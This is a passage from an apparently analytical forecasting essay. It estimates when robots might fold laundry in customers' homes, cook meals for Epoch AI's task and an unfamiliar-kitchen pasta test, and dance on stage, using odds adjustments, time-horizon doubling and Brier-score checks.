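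| One robot has to meet every condition, including speed and bed sheets | 1/2 | 53% |

The factor of 3 is about what the waiting-time rule gives if effort doubles every five years. The factor of 4 reflects the success rates of 95% on T-shirts and 75% on jeans, as well as Holson's experience of underestimating simple grippers. The last factor is there because no robot has yet met all the conditions at once.

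The odds rule gives a similar answer. Figure's pretrained policy succeeded in 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, though the chores involved towels, beds and tidying. To reach 90%, its odds of success would have to double almost three times. That would take 1.4 years if they doubled every six months, 2.8 years if they doubled every year, and 4.7 years at Tesla's rate. The robot would meet the deadline in the first two cases but not the third.

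Effort and progress overlap as evidence, because the extra effort produced much of the progress. With factors of 2 and 3 instead, the chance falls to 36%. A more optimistic forecaster who uses factors of 4 and 5 and multiplies by 2/3 for the combined conditions gets 71%. A reasonable range is therefore about 35% to 70%.

The question resolves "yes" only if somebody runs the test in time. Once such a robot is on sale, a consumer magazine could buy one and try it in 20 homes, so a 65% chance of a timely test seems fair. This lowers the estimate to about 34%, with a range of 20% to 55%.

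The most informative measure would be the number of remote corrections that robots like Isaac 1 need per load of ordinary clothes in customers' homes. If that number fell below one by the end of 2027, the chance that a capable robot exists by the deadline should rise from 53% to about 80%. If workers were still correcting ten folds per load, the chance should fall below 30%. A new video of a robot folding shirts, however fast, should hardly change the forecast, because several companies have already shown robots doing this.

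### Epoch AI's cooking task

Epoch AI's cooking task is to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the chopping and peeling, and to learn similar recipes from a few examples. A robot trained on spaghetti bolognese, for instance, should quickly learn carbonara. Rivière and Denain ask for a reasonable standard, such as pasta that isn't badly overcooked, but don't set a success rate.

A forecast needs a threshold for success, so suppose the robot must succeed in eight of ten attempts at each dish, and at one new recipe of each kind, by the end of 2029. It must work without anyone steering it. The kitchen can be the developer's own, because Epoch AI's description doesn't require an unfamiliar one.

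The waiting-time rule is not much help here because its estimates range from 4% to 50%. A better starting point is the 30% from the AI Impacts survey, roughly the share of remaining milestones that AI reached in three years.

| Step | Odds multiplied by | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Start: survey milestones | – | 30% |
| Robots lagged behind software on that survey | 1/2 | 18% |
| Rapid progress during 2026 | 4 | 46% |
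| Three dishes, new recipes and mistakes that can't be undone | 1/2 | 30% |

The first adjustment comes from the survey's three robot tasks. If each had a 30% chance of becoming feasible in every three-year period, about two should have become feasible in ten years, but at most one has.

The evidence of progress includes the live 22-step dish and Skild's robot, which cooked a pancake after watching one example. Results from the simulated contest are more mixed. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the robot cooked brisket and frozen pie in seven of ten attempts each, but failed all ten attempts each at Brussels sprouts and pizza. In the pizza attempts, it still met 65% of the conditions on average. The robot can evidently do much of the work of making a pizza without finishing one, which is the main reason for halving the odds in the last step.

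The adjustments happen to cancel out, leaving 30%. Someone who doubts that the survey is good evidence about robots could leave out the first adjustment and get 46%. Keeping that adjustment but giving the evidence from 2026 less weight, with a factor of 2 instead of 4, gives 18%. A range of about 20% to 45% roughly spans these estimates.

For the pasta question, a robot has to cook only one dish and doesn't have to learn recipes, but it has to work in unfamiliar kitchens. Time horizons give a rough idea of how far away that is. The best BEHAVIOR team finished 48.2% of chores that took people just under six minutes on average, so its horizon was about six minutes. A robot would need a horizon of about two hours to cook a half-hour dinner 80% of the time, which is 20 times as long, or a little over four doublings.

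If the horizon doubles every six months, a robot would get there in early 2029. Doubling every 12 months would move the date to early 2031, and Tesla's pace would move it to early 2034. These estimates start from a horizon measured in a simulation with familiar chores, so the dates for real kitchens should be later. A person also works faster by hand than by steering a robot, so the starting horizon is probably shorter than six minutes. But part of the half hour is spent waiting for water to boil, so the dinner is easier than its length suggests.

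Only the fastest of these cases meets the deadline, with less than a year to spare. A 35% chance that a capable robot exists by the end of 2029 therefore seems fair, and is slightly above the estimate for Epoch AI's task. If such a robot has a 60% chance of taking and passing an announced test in ten kitchens, the pasta question has about a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A range of 10% to 40% would be reasonable.

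The most useful evidence for both cooking questions would be the first honestly reported success rate for making a whole meal. If a company reported at the end of 2027 that its robot had made pasta in three of ten unfamiliar kitchens, the robot would need just over three doublings to reach 80%. That would take 1.6 years at the fast pace, so the chance of a capable robot by the deadline should rise to about 50%. If no company had reported even one such meal by the end of 2027, the chance should fall to about 10%.

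### Dancing, as seen from early 2025

A forecast about dancing from early 2025 can already be checked against what happened. A forecaster in February 2025 would have just seen Unitree's humanoids perform stiffly at that year's gala. The forecaster's question is whether, by the end of February 2026, a group of humanoids will perform a choreographed routine with jumps and flips on a public stage, with nobody controlling them remotely.

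A 30% chance over three years is about 11% over one year.

| Step | Odds multiplied by | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Start: survey milestones, one year | – | 11% |
| Robots can practise the routine in simulation | 4 | 34% |
| The stage is flat and the robots can rehearse on it | 2 | 50% |
| The next gala gives companies a deadline and a huge audience | 2 | 67% |

A forecast between 50% and 80% would have been reasonable, depending on how much weight the forecaster gave to simulation. The answer was yes, because of the routine at the 2026 gala. A forecast of 67% gets a Brier score of 0.11, while the 11% base rate alone would have scored 0.79.

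This is weak evidence that the method works, because the factors were identified after the event, when it is easy to think of reasons for a success. A second question from the same month, whether a humanoid would dance for three hours without a break by February 2026, is a harder test. No humanoid appears to have done so, and Unitree's G1 still overheats well before three hours.

A forecaster who considered only that robot dancing was improving quickly might have given this question 67% too, for a score of 0.45. The average score over both questions would then be 0.28, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. If the forecaster had also checked how long the motors run before they overheat and divided the odds by ten, the forecast for this question would have been 17% and the average score 0.07.

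In early 2025, seeing a robot of the same model land a backflip in a laboratory, even if it usually fell, should have changed the first forecast more than any other observation. It would have shown that the motors were strong enough and that the robot mainly needed practice, which simulation makes easier. A forecaster who thought this observation was five times as likely if the answer was going to be yes than if it was going to be no would have gone from 67% to 91%. For three hours of dancing, the backflip would have been almost irrelevant, and the temperature of the leg motors after half an hour would have been much more useful.
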